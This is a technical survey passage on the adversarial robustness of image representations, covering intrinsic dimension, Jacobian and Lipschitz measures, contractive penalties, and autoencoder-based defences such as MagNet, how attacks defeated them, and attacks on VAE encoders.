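Local intrinsic dimension (LID) describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The exponents, 2 and 3, are the dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give the general definition. If $F(r)$ is the probability that another data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, then

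$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

In practice, researchers estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

The estimate is high when most neighbours are nearly as far away as the $k$-th. When the estimate is 14.48, the geometric mean of the $k$ distances is 93% of the largest, and when it is 6.47, the geometric mean is 86% of the largest. Tightly clustered data tend to have low estimates.

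Amsaleg and colleagues proved in 2017 that the perturbation needed to reorder a point's neighbours shrinks towards zero as the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the number of data points grow. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) derives a similar dependence with a different proof. The theorem suggests that features with a low LID should be harder to attack.

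The Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel, determines how much small changes are stretched. For a small perturbation $\delta$, $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$, and the Jacobian norm is the largest possible value of $\|J\delta\|_2 / \|\delta\|_2$. Sitawarin and Wagner averaged both quantities over the first 1,000 test digits, using the same layer as in their robustness tests.

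| Features | LID | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, ℓ2 adversarial training | 9.74 | 0.29 |
| Raw pixels | 12.87 | 1 |
| Autoencoder | 14.48 | 1.47 |
| Basic network, ℓ2 adversarial training | 6.47 | 1.76 |
| VAE | 9.38 | 2.12 |
| Basic network, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 6.58 | 9.45 |
| Basic network | 8.51 | 26.24 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 7.00 | 37.83 |

LID predicts robustness poorly here. The autoencoder has the highest LID and raw pixels the second highest, yet these two were the hardest to attack when no adversarial training was used. One likely reason is that the theorem is about the order of the neighbours, not their labels. Swapping the first and tenth neighbours of a 4 doesn't affect its classification if both are 4s. Training with labels packs each class together, which lowers the LID, but it can also make the features more sensitive. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest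 this explains why the soft nearest neighbour loss gave a low LID but the highest Jacobian norm and the least robust features.

The Jacobian norm is a better indicator of robustness, except for the VAE. The autoencoder, the raw pixels and the two networks with ℓ2 adversarial training all have small norms and were all robust. Sitawarin and Wagner treat the two measures as a sanity check on their attacks, not as an accurate measurement of robustness.

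### Why the Jacobian norm cannot rank encoders

Multiplying every feature by ten makes the Jacobian norm ten times larger but doesn't change a kNN classifier's answers, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. Rescaling doesn't affect LID, because its estimate uses only ratios of distances.

On MNIST, the basic network's norm was twelve times the VAE's, yet the attack needed perturbations of almost the same length against both (2.11 and 2.09). After ℓ2 adversarial training, the basic network's norm was six times the autoencoder's, and the two were again about equally robust.

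How hard a representation is to attack depends on how far its features move compared with how far they would have to move to reach another class. To a first approximation, an encoder that stretches changes by a factor of 26 and keeps its classes 52 apart is as hard to attack as one that stretches them by 2 and keeps its classes 4 apart. The VAE's classes may lie closer together than the basic network's, but Sitawarin and Wagner did not report those distances, so their figures can't confirm this. The norm also describes only the worst direction for a very small change, and that direction need not lead towards another class.

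Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far features move under attack in a way that does not depend on scale. They compressed the features to three dimensions, then divided the average movement under attack by the median distance between clean images. They compared 48 small MNIST networks, most of them adversarially trained with one of three single-step attacks.

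Under FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy fell by 85.6 points for the undefended networks, by 72.1 for those trained on what the researchers call ℓ∞ perturbations, and by 32.6 for those trained on FGSM. Normalised feature movement followed the same order, at 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206. When each network faced only the attack it had trained on, however, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy although their features moved the most. The attack they faced is much weaker than FGSM, because it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full budget, while FGSM changes every pixel by that amount. The reversal probably reflects this difference in attack strength more than a conflict between geometry and accuracy.

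### A certificate for the nearest neighbour

For a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour ($k = 1$), the comparison between stretching and class distance becomes an exact guarantee. Suppose the encoder $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that for any two images

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

Let $a$ be the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest training example of the correct class, $b$ the distance to the nearest example of any wrong class, and $m = b - a$ the margin. If $m$ is positive, no perturbation shorter than $m/(2L)$ can change the label.

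The proof needs only the triangle inequality. A perturbation δ moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The nearest correct example is then at most $a + L\|\delta\|_2$ away, and every wrong example is at least $b - L\|\delta\|_2$ away. The label stays the same as long as

$$a + L\|\delta\|_2 < b - L\|\delta\|_2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \|\delta\|_2 < \frac{b-a}{2L} = \frac{m}{2L}$$

If an image of a 4 is 3.0 away from its nearest wrong example and 1.2 away from its nearest correct example, the margin is 1.8, so with $L = 1$ the certificate is 0.9. After a perturbation of length 0.8, the correct example is at most 2.0 away and the wrong one at least 2.2. Multiplying all the features by ten raises $m$ and $L$ tenfold, so the certificate is still 0.9.

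The bound is often too low. On raw pixels, the exact distance from the image to the boundary halfway between the two examples is $(b^2 - a^2)/(2d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the examples. If $d = 3.6$, the boundary is 1.05 away. The bound equals the exact distance only when the image lies on the straight line between the two examples, which makes $d = a + b = 4.2$.

The argument also works for other classifiers. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) gives the general form. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L and the classifier's label stays the same within distance ε of an image's features, then the label also stays the same within distance ε/L of the image itself.

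Almost any encoder has a Lipschitz constant, since, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has one. It is harder to find the constant and to get certificates large enough to be useful. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers. The Jacobian norms in the table can't replace it because they are averages over 1,000 images, while $L$ has to hold everywhere.

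### A Lipschitz autoencoder, trained with labels

Sitawarin and Wagner built an autoencoder whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. Its loss was

$$\|g(f(x)) - x\|_2^2 - \min\Big\{\min_{x' \in B_x} \|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2,\; T\Big\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the latent code and $B_x$ contains the images in the same training batch with a different label. The second term pushes the codes of different classes apart, up to a threshold $T$. It needs labels, so this autoencoder is not an example of learning without them.

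The certificates come from several layers, each with a nearest-neighbour classifier on top. The last two columns show the share of test digits whose label cannot be changed by any perturbation of the given length.

| Layer | Clean accuracy | Average certificate | Certified at ℓ2 0.5 | Certified at ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
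| Second | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Each layer can preserve or shrink distances but not enlarge them. The margins shrink as the image passes through the network, but the formula still divides them by 2. Raw pixels again perform better, and even with labels the encoder adds less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

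Some of the fall from 80% to 27% may come from using a Lipschitz constant that is too high for the deeper layers, so the fall doesn't prove that the latent code is easier to attack. Sitawarin and Wagner used $L = 1$ for every layer, but if a layer halved every distance, the true constant would also halve and the correct certificate would not change. Attacks would help to settle this, but the paper reports one only for the first layer, where the mean perturbation norm was 1.82, about twice the average certificate.

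Later work on Lipschitz classifiers reduces the shrinkage with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses them to scale certified classifiers to billions of parameters, with better clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on datasets up to ImageNet. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses Lipschitz constraints to certify the robustness of VAEs.

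### Penalising the Jacobian

A certificate needs a limit on stretching that holds everywhere. A cheaper option is to discourage stretching only at the training images, and researchers tried this before anyone had described adversarial examples in deep networks. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, added the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction loss $\ell$ of an autoencoder:

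$$\sum_x \Big( \ell\big(x, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2 \Big), \qquad \|J_f(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the Jacobian norm listed in the table of MNIST networks, so a low Frobenius norm also limits the worst-case stretch. On its own, the penalty would make the encoder give every image the same features. Reconstruction prevents this because the decoder needs different features to reconstruct different training images. The encoder therefore contracts most directions strongly but preserves those in which the data vary.

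An encoder could shrink all its features and the decoder could enlarge them again, which would lower the penalty without making the features more stable. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by making the decoder use the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix.

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm to about a twenty-fourth of the plain autoencoder's. After fine-tuning, the classification error was 1.14%, compared with 1.78% for the plain autoencoder. Rifai and colleagues did not attack the networks, and there is reason to doubt that the low norm would have given much protection. The penalty covers only infinitesimal changes, as *Representation Learning* (2012) points out, but an attacker takes steps of finite size.

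Gradient masking is the other concern. On average, 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were saturated, with outputs below 0.05 or above 0.95, where the sigmoid function is nearly flat. An attack on the features computes its gradient through the same Jacobian that the penalty shrinks, so it could stall even if a somewhat larger step would switch a unit from one extreme to the other. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in deep autoencoders, where layers that nearly erase some directions make the attack's gradient vanish, so standard attacks can overstate robustness.

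Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the contractive penalty to classifiers trained with labels. They had first put an autoencoder in front of a classifier to clean up adversarial digits. The autoencoder removed most of the existing perturbations, but new attacks on the two networks together needed less distortion than attacks on the classifier alone. For their convolutional network, the distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They concluded that the network should be trained end to end for stability.

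Penalising the Jacobian of the whole network was too expensive, so their deep contractive network adds a penalty for each layer $h_j$:

$$\sum_x \Big( L(x, y) + \sum_j \lambda_j \Big\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\Big\|_2 \Big)$$

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so keeping each one small limits the product. But the penalty applies equally to all directions within a layer, including those that have no effect on later layers.

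The penalty raised the average distortion needed for a successful attack by only 8% to 27% across four MNIST networks. The largest rise was from 0.084 to 0.107, and the attack still succeeded on every image. In one of these networks, adding random noise to all layers during training worked almost as well as the penalty. The average distortion was 0.099 with noise and 0.102 with the penalty, and the clean error was 2.0% in both cases.

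These figures also come from an early attack, L-BFGS. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since. Ma and colleagues classify Gu and Rigazio's method as gradient masking and list it among the defences that optimisation attacks such as Carlini-Wagner can generally evade, at least in part.

### Lipschitz training in 2026

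Khan and colleagues returned to the idea with stronger attacks. They trained small convolutional encoders with labels and compared each image $x$ with a noisy copy $x'$. The penalty applied only when the features moved too far:

$$\max\big\{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2 - L^2\|x - x'\|_2^2,\; 0\big\}$$

They then froze the encoder and tested three classifiers on top of it, including one that assigns each image the class of the nearest of ten learned prototypes.

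On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, while all the models without the penalty fell to nearly zero. With the penalty, the mean ℓ2 norm of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations rose from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but stayed at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette it rose only from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs. The prototype classifier's clean accuracy on Imagenette also fell by nine points.

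Reducing $L$ also shrinks the distances between classes, so it does not necessarily make the features more robust. Khan and colleagues point this out, and their training curves are consistent with it, since their chosen target of $L = 0.032$ gave almost the same curves as $L = 0$. At $L = 0$, the method is close to a contractive autoencoder's penalty, because for small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ the expected squared movement of the features is $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, which is proportional to that penalty. The classification loss keeps the features apart here, as reconstruction does in the contractive autoencoder.

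The trained encoders exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10, so $\varepsilon/L$ is not a certificate for them. Random noise is also a mild test. The MNIST encoder maps 784 pixels to 16 features, so if it is roughly linear over the distance the noise covers, its worst direction stretches changes at least $\sqrt{784/16} = 7$ times as much as a typical random direction.

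Khan and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. This gave the attack a misleading gradient and made the models look much more robust than they were. Others could easily make the same mistake.

### Narrow codes

Compression may also reduce robustness by making features interfere with each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that represent more classes than a layer has dimensions. The directions for different classes then can't all be at right angles, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects.

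They first trained a linear network on an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, the correct class is the one with the most evidence, and the network must pass this evidence through $m$ dimensions. With $m = 2$, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With $m = 5$ and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. In this setting, representing more classes in the same number of dimensions makes the representation easier to attack.

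The effect on robust accuracy almost disappeared on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues put bottlenecks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions before the last layer of a vision transformer trained with labels on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% as the bottleneck widened, but accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images that the narrowest network classified correctly, about 20% survived the attack, compared with about 15% for the widest. When the bottleneck was narrow, the perturbations closely followed the overlaps between classes, so the attacks were using those overlaps. When little overlap remained, the attacks exploited other weaknesses.

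A layer's features can also occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 512 features of a ResNet-18, a common image network. The count was 12 after standard training and 143 after adversarial training. By this count, the more robust features occupy more dimensions. On MNIST, however, adversarial training lowered the basic network's LID from 8.51 to 6.47. The two measures can move in opposite directions because principal components describe the spread of the whole dataset, while LID describes the surroundings of a single image.

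## Autoencoders placed before or inside a classifier

Most autoencoder defences use the autoencoder as a filter, unlike the nearest-neighbour experiments, which extract features from one. The defender trains it on ordinary images and places it in front of a classifier, hoping that rebuilding the image will remove the perturbation.

Let $R(x) = g(f(x))$ be the rebuilt image and $J_R$ its Jacobian. A small perturbation δ then reaches the classifier as

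$$R(x+\delta) - R(x) \approx J_R\,\delta$$

An autoencoder strongly shrinks perturbations in many directions, so it removes much of a perturbation that was computed without taking it into account. But an attacker who differentiates through both the autoencoder and the classifier can confine the perturbation to directions that $J_R$ preserves or stretches. Gu and Rigazio saw both effects when they used an autoencoder to clean adversarial digits. They suggested that an autoencoder trained without the classification objective has more blind spots with respect to that objective.

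### MagNet and its defeat

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assumed that natural images occupy a thin region in the space of all images and that adversarial images lie outside it. In their defence, each detector computes the reconstruction error $\|x - g(f(x))\|$ and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold. A reformer then replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction before classification. The autoencoders learn only from clean images, and on MNIST each detector rejected at most 0.1% of the clean validation digits.

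MagNet's autoencoders hardly compress the image. The narrowest layer of the MNIST reformer holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the image. The CIFAR-10 version has no pooling, and Meng and Chen trained it to remove random noise. MagNet is therefore more a test of denoising than of compact codes.

Against Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 perturbations computed for the undefended classifier, MagNet raised accuracy from 0% to 99.5% on MNIST and from 0% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Rejected adversarial images count as correct in these figures. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

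When the attack on CIFAR-10 took the reformer into account, accuracy dropped to zero. Meng and Chen reported this themselves and responded by hiding from the attacker which autoencoder was in use. They trained eight autoencoders, with an extra loss term that pushed their outputs apart, and picked one at random at test time. Accuracy recovered to about 81%, mostly because the attack targeted only one autoencoder, whereas a better attacker would target all eight. The perturbation nearly always worked against the targeted autoencoder, but accuracy with any of the other seven stayed at about 92%, and seven eighths of 92% is about 81%.

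Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did roughly that without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for a single perturbation that worked on all of them:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x+\delta)\big) + d\sum_j \max\{D_j(x+\delta) - \tau_j,\, 0\}$$

Here $R_j$ is a reformer, $D_j$ is a detector's error score, and $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold. The loss $\ell$ stays high until the classifier chooses the attacker's target class. Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so a perturbation that passed them was more likely to pass the defense's detectors too. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

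MagNet made the attack somewhat harder. The mean ℓ2 norm of perturbations aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Some of that increase probably occurred because the perturbations had to work on autoencoders the attackers had never seen. Carlini and Wagner also didn't tune their settings, and they expected tuning to reduce the norm.

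They also looked at why a related defence, APE-GAN, failed. APE-GAN cleans images with a generator network instead of an autoencoder. The mean distance between the adversarial images and the originals was 4.3 before cleaning and 5.8 after, so cleaning amplified the perturbations.

Even an attacker who knows nothing of MagNet can get past it more often by changing the norm used to limit the perturbation. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines ℓ1 perturbations, which keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) confirms that MagNet is less effective against these than against ℓ2 perturbations.

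### The claim of inherent robustness

In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) argued that autoencoders are inherently robust and that the gains in robustness do not come from gradient masking. Their first design places a plain autoencoder, with three convolutional layers each in the encoder and decoder, in front of a classifier. The classifier is LeNet5, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and the much deeper VGG16 for CIFAR-10. The autoencoder is trained only to minimise squared reconstruction error. The attacks use gradients through both networks, so this is a fairer test than MagNet's main one.

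The table gives accuracy under attack, with ℓ∞ budgets in steps of 1/255.

| Dataset and attack | ε | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0 | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 20 | 69.9% | 89.0% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 80 | 2.2% | 50.2% |
| MNIST, PGD | 20 | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, PGD | 80 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | none | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0 | 89.7% | 88.3% |
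| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 5 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 5 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | none | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The increase in accuracy from 30.6% to 71.2% is the best evidence for the claim, but it depends on the perturbation budget. If the autoencoder only made successful attacks require somewhat larger perturbations, as MagNet did, accuracy would rise a lot at a budget where many images are close to being misclassified and hardly at all at a much larger budget. The MNIST results fit that pattern. The CIFAR-10 results show very little robustness.

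The Carlini-Wagner rows are weak evidence either way. The attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so given enough effort it should fool almost any network on almost every image. The length of the perturbation would be more informative, but Kim and colleagues do not report it. They also probably did not run the attack at full strength, since it left the undefended MNIST classifier with 8.5% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner's own version succeeded on every image against an undefended network.

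### Does the autoencoder mask gradients?

To rule out gradient masking, Kim and colleagues computed perturbations on substitute networks and transferred them. With substitutes of the same architecture, PGD at ε = 80 on MNIST left 71.9% accuracy with the autoencoder and 1.1% without it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, the figures were 44.9% and 18.3%. With substitutes of a different architecture, they were 81.4% and 65.6% on MNIST, and 49.5% and 28.6% on CIFAR-10. (One part of these results looks like a copying error, because FGSM and PGD have identical accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 5.)

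These results are evidence against severe gradient masking. On MNIST at ε = 80, PGD through the autoencoder cut accuracy to 2.5%, far lower than any transferred attack did, so the gradients were clearly useful. The results are weaker evidence that the autoencoder is robust, because MagNet's autoencoders also withstood perturbations computed for a single other autoencoder but failed when Carlini and Wagner computed them for 32 at once.

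Milder gradient masking is harder to rule out, and it can occur even when the front end is differentiable. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a fully differentiable denoising network before a frozen classifier and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch, with a tiny learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 88% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts, but only 1% under the Square attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. Accuracy was 0% when PGD took its gradients from the classifier alone.

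Their denoiser has a shortcut from input to output and no bottleneck, so the result does not apply directly to Kim's autoencoder. But it does show that Kim and colleagues left out two tests, a query-based attack and an attack that bypasses the autoencoder when computing gradients. The bypass suits any network whose output is close to its input.

They measured the average size of the gradient, but their account of the MNIST result is inconsistent. On CIFAR-10 the gradient rose from 0.0059 to 0.0069 with the autoencoder. On MNIST their table shows a rise from 0.00089 to 0.0043, but they write that the gradient fell and that this may have contributed to the robustness there. The exponent of the 0.00089 is probably a misprint, because the table sets that figure in bold, and the bold figure for CIFAR-10 is the larger of the two. If the true figure is 0.0089, the autoencoder roughly halved the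 gradient on MNIST, the one dataset where it clearly helped.

Gradient size is a poor test of gradient masking because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient, so halving every gradient does not change either attack. Kim and colleagues also measured the gradient after the softmax, the step that turns class scores into probabilities. A more confident network has smaller gradients there even if its decision boundaries are no farther from the inputs.

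In their last experiment with this design, Kim and colleagues put the autoencoder in front of an adversarially trained classifier. They reasoned that if the two methods are robust for the same reason, combining them should add little. The autoencoder still raised robust accuracy significantly on MNIST, though by less than before, and lowered it on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the reason may be the same, but that would not by itself explain the drop on CIFAR-10. A simpler possibility is that the classifier was trained to withstand attacks on sharp photographs but then received slightly blurred reconstructions.

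### One encoder for both tasks

With the autoencoder in front, the classifier still learns its own features from labels, so the first design does not really test features learned by reconstruction. The second comes closer. A single encoder feeds both a decoder and a classification layer, and training on MNIST minimises

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda L_{rec}$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the classification loss and $L_{rec}$ the squared reconstruction error. In an alternating version, each classification update precedes γ updates on reconstruction alone. Kim and colleagues report these accuracies:

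| Training | FGSM, ε = 20 | FGSM, ε = 50 | PGD, ε = 20 | PGD, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 63.7% | 9.3% | 28.8% | 0.02% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 69.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% | 0.20% |
| Joint, λ = 4 | 72.5% | 13.5% | 39.9% | 0.51% |
| Alternating, γ = 1 | 69.0% | 13.6% | 40.4% | 0.37% |
| Alternating, γ = 2 | 70.3% | 14.7% | 49.5% | 4.89% |

Accuracy rises with the weight of reconstruction in every column, which is stronger evidence than a single comparison. Robust accuracy fell overall when λ exceeded 4 or γ exceeded 2, and Kim and colleagues think this was because training then gave too little priority to classification.

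Kim and colleagues explain the gains by supposing that adversarial perturbations exploit information about the class, which an autoencoder never learns. This cannot be the full explanation, because the encoder in this design also learns from labels, and the classification layer needs class information. Reconstruction may simply act as a regulariser that keeps the encoder from fitting the labels too closely. Random noise did almost as well as Gu and Rigazio's penalty, so a control such as added noise matters, but Kim and colleagues did not include one. They also do not report clean accuracy for these networks or the spread over repeated runs, and their alternating version adds training steps as well as reconstruction.

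*A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries* (2021) uses a similar combination with a more modest goal. Its encoder compresses each class into a separate region, and its decoder rebuilds the image for comparison with the input, as a check on the predicted class. The paper treats adversarial examples as seemingly inevitable and has the network return a short list of possible labels. The list almost always contains the correct label, but this is a much weaker requirement than robust accuracy.

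### Training one autoencoder against another

Reconstruction can also include the attack. Vigouroux and Picard (2018), in *FUNN*, trained two autoencoders against each other on MNIST without labels. The attacker $A$ perturbs the image, and the defender $D$ tries to recover the original by minimising $L(x, D(A(x)))$. The attacker solves

$$\min_A\; L(A(x), x) \quad\text{with}\quad L\big(x, D(A(x))\big) \ge \beta$$

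Vigouroux and Picard used adversarial training with a learned attacker in place of PGD. The attacker network searches for the smallest change that worsens the defender network's reconstruction by at least β. They first trained both networks on clean images, then froze the defender's decoder, so that its encoder had to give a perturbed digit nearly the same code as the clean one.

To enforce the condition, they add a penalty to the attacker's loss, printed as $\gamma\max(L(x, D(A(x))) - \beta,\, 0)$. The sign is wrong, because this term penalizes successful attacks, so the attacker would do best to return the image unchanged. This is probably another misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method would need to reverse the sign.

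For the test, Vigouroux and Picard trained a small classifier with labels on the frozen encoder and attacked the two together. The DeepFool attack repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest boundary. In its ℓ2 form with 50 steps, it succeeded on 94.41% of digits with an ordinary autoencoder and 0.54% with FUNN. With 1,000 steps, its success rate against FUNN rose to 15.25%. The ℓ∞ form succeeded on 4.13% of digits at 50 steps but 89.20% at 200. Vigouroux and Picard acknowledge that FGSM with larger perturbations succeeded almost every time.

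They defend the 1,000-step result by noting that the successful perturbations had a mean norm of 0.73, far above β = 0.01. But β seems to be a squared error averaged over pixels, which would put it on a different scale from the norm. An average of 0.01 over 784 pixels corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 2.8.

More seriously, the comparison with MagNet uses the wrong figures. Vigouroux and Picard list attack success rates against MagNet of 3.2% for FGSM and 4.8% for iterated FGSM, both higher than FUNN's 1.61% and 1.25%. In Meng and Chen's results, 3.2% and 4.8% are the rates for the classifier without MagNet. With MagNet, neither attack succeeded on any digit, though neither was designed to evade the defence.

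The DeepFool results for FUNN also cast doubt on one of Kim's results. Under DeepFool, Kim's MNIST classifier had 0.88% accuracy without the autoencoder and 37.67% with it. Like Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool has no limit on perturbation size, so the higher figure suggests that the search stopped too early. Kim and colleagues do not state the number of steps.

### Stronger tests since 2020

Some later defences were tested less thoroughly than Kim and colleagues' was. In *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning*, Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas (2020) placed an autoencoder before MNIST classifiers but attacked the neural networks only with variants of FGSM. Nobody appears to have repeated Kim's joint-loss experiment with stronger attacks, though the first design has had better tests.

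In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put several autoencoders before a large frozen vision transformer and attacked the whole pipeline with 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 1.19% with no autoencoder and 4.95% with one trained only to reconstruct, close to Kim's result. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct perturbed images raised accuracy to 7.73%.

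Their own method reached 40.31% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%. It trains the autoencoder without labels, adding a contrastive term to the reconstruction loss to keep the latent codes of a clean image and its perturbed version similar, relative to the codes of other images.

Liu and colleagues prove that a low reconstruction error, even on perturbed images, does not guarantee a robust classifier. They construct a case in which the rebuilt image is almost perfect but the remaining error falls where the classifier is extremely sensitive. They also bound the extra classification loss under attack by a quantity that shrinks as the contrastive term shrinks. This bound requires the prediction to change smoothly with the latent code. In their pipeline, the latent code passes through the decoder and an ordinary transformer before the prediction is made, so the constant in the bound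 could be very large.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. AutoAttack is supposed to be stronger than PGD, yet the method kept 66.05% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 40.31% under PGD. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the reconstruction-only autoencoder had 93.43% accuracy after 10 PGD steps but 67.79% after 20. Longer or better attacks might well lower all these figures.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders built for image compression in front of ImageNet classifiers. Some learn only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others also learn realism, meaning that the distribution of reconstructions should match that of natural images. For each type, the paper reported the most effective of several attacks, including one that replaced the compressor's gradient with that of a network trained to imitate it.

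Reconstructing the input closely gave little protection by itself. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a ResNet-50 had 0.02% accuracy behind the Hyperprior compressor and 6.65% behind HiFiC, its high-realism counterpart. Raising the realism setting in another model, CRDR, increased accuracy from 8.60% to 21.18%. At 16/255, the same change increased it only from 4.10% to 7.98%.

Räber and colleagues argue that a realistic decoder generates plausible texture that covers the perturbation and keeps the image within the range the classifier was trained on. They conclude that gradient masking does not explain the robustness. However, their standard attack ran for only 10 PGD steps, and in the SVHN test by Liu and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 lowered the plain autoencoder's accuracy by 26 points.

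## Attacks on variational autoencoders and training against them

Researchers have mostly attacked VAEs through the encoder, testing how far a small change to an image can move its latent code. An ordinary VAE is easy to attack this way. Changing the latent noise, the weight of the KL term or the number of latent layers gives small or mixed improvements in robustness. The large improvements come from training the encoder on new images generated by an attack or by the decoder.

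### Steering the code

Suppose an attacker wants a VAE to rebuild an image of a 4 as a 9. The encoder maps the 4, $x^r$, to a Gaussian distribution $q(z|x^r)$, and maps some image of a 9, $x^t$, to $q(z|x^t)$. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, look for the perturbation that brings the first distribution closest to the second:

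$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \mathrm{SKL}\big[q(z|x^r+\delta),\, q(z|x^t)\big]$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and SKL averages it over both orders. If the two Gaussians share a standard deviation σ, SKL equals $\|\mu - \mu'\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$, which is half the squared distance between the means, with distance measured in standard deviations of the noise.

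Without a target image, the attacker pushes the distribution as far as possible from where it started. For small perturbations, Kuzina and colleagues approximate this by

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \|J\delta\|_2^2$$

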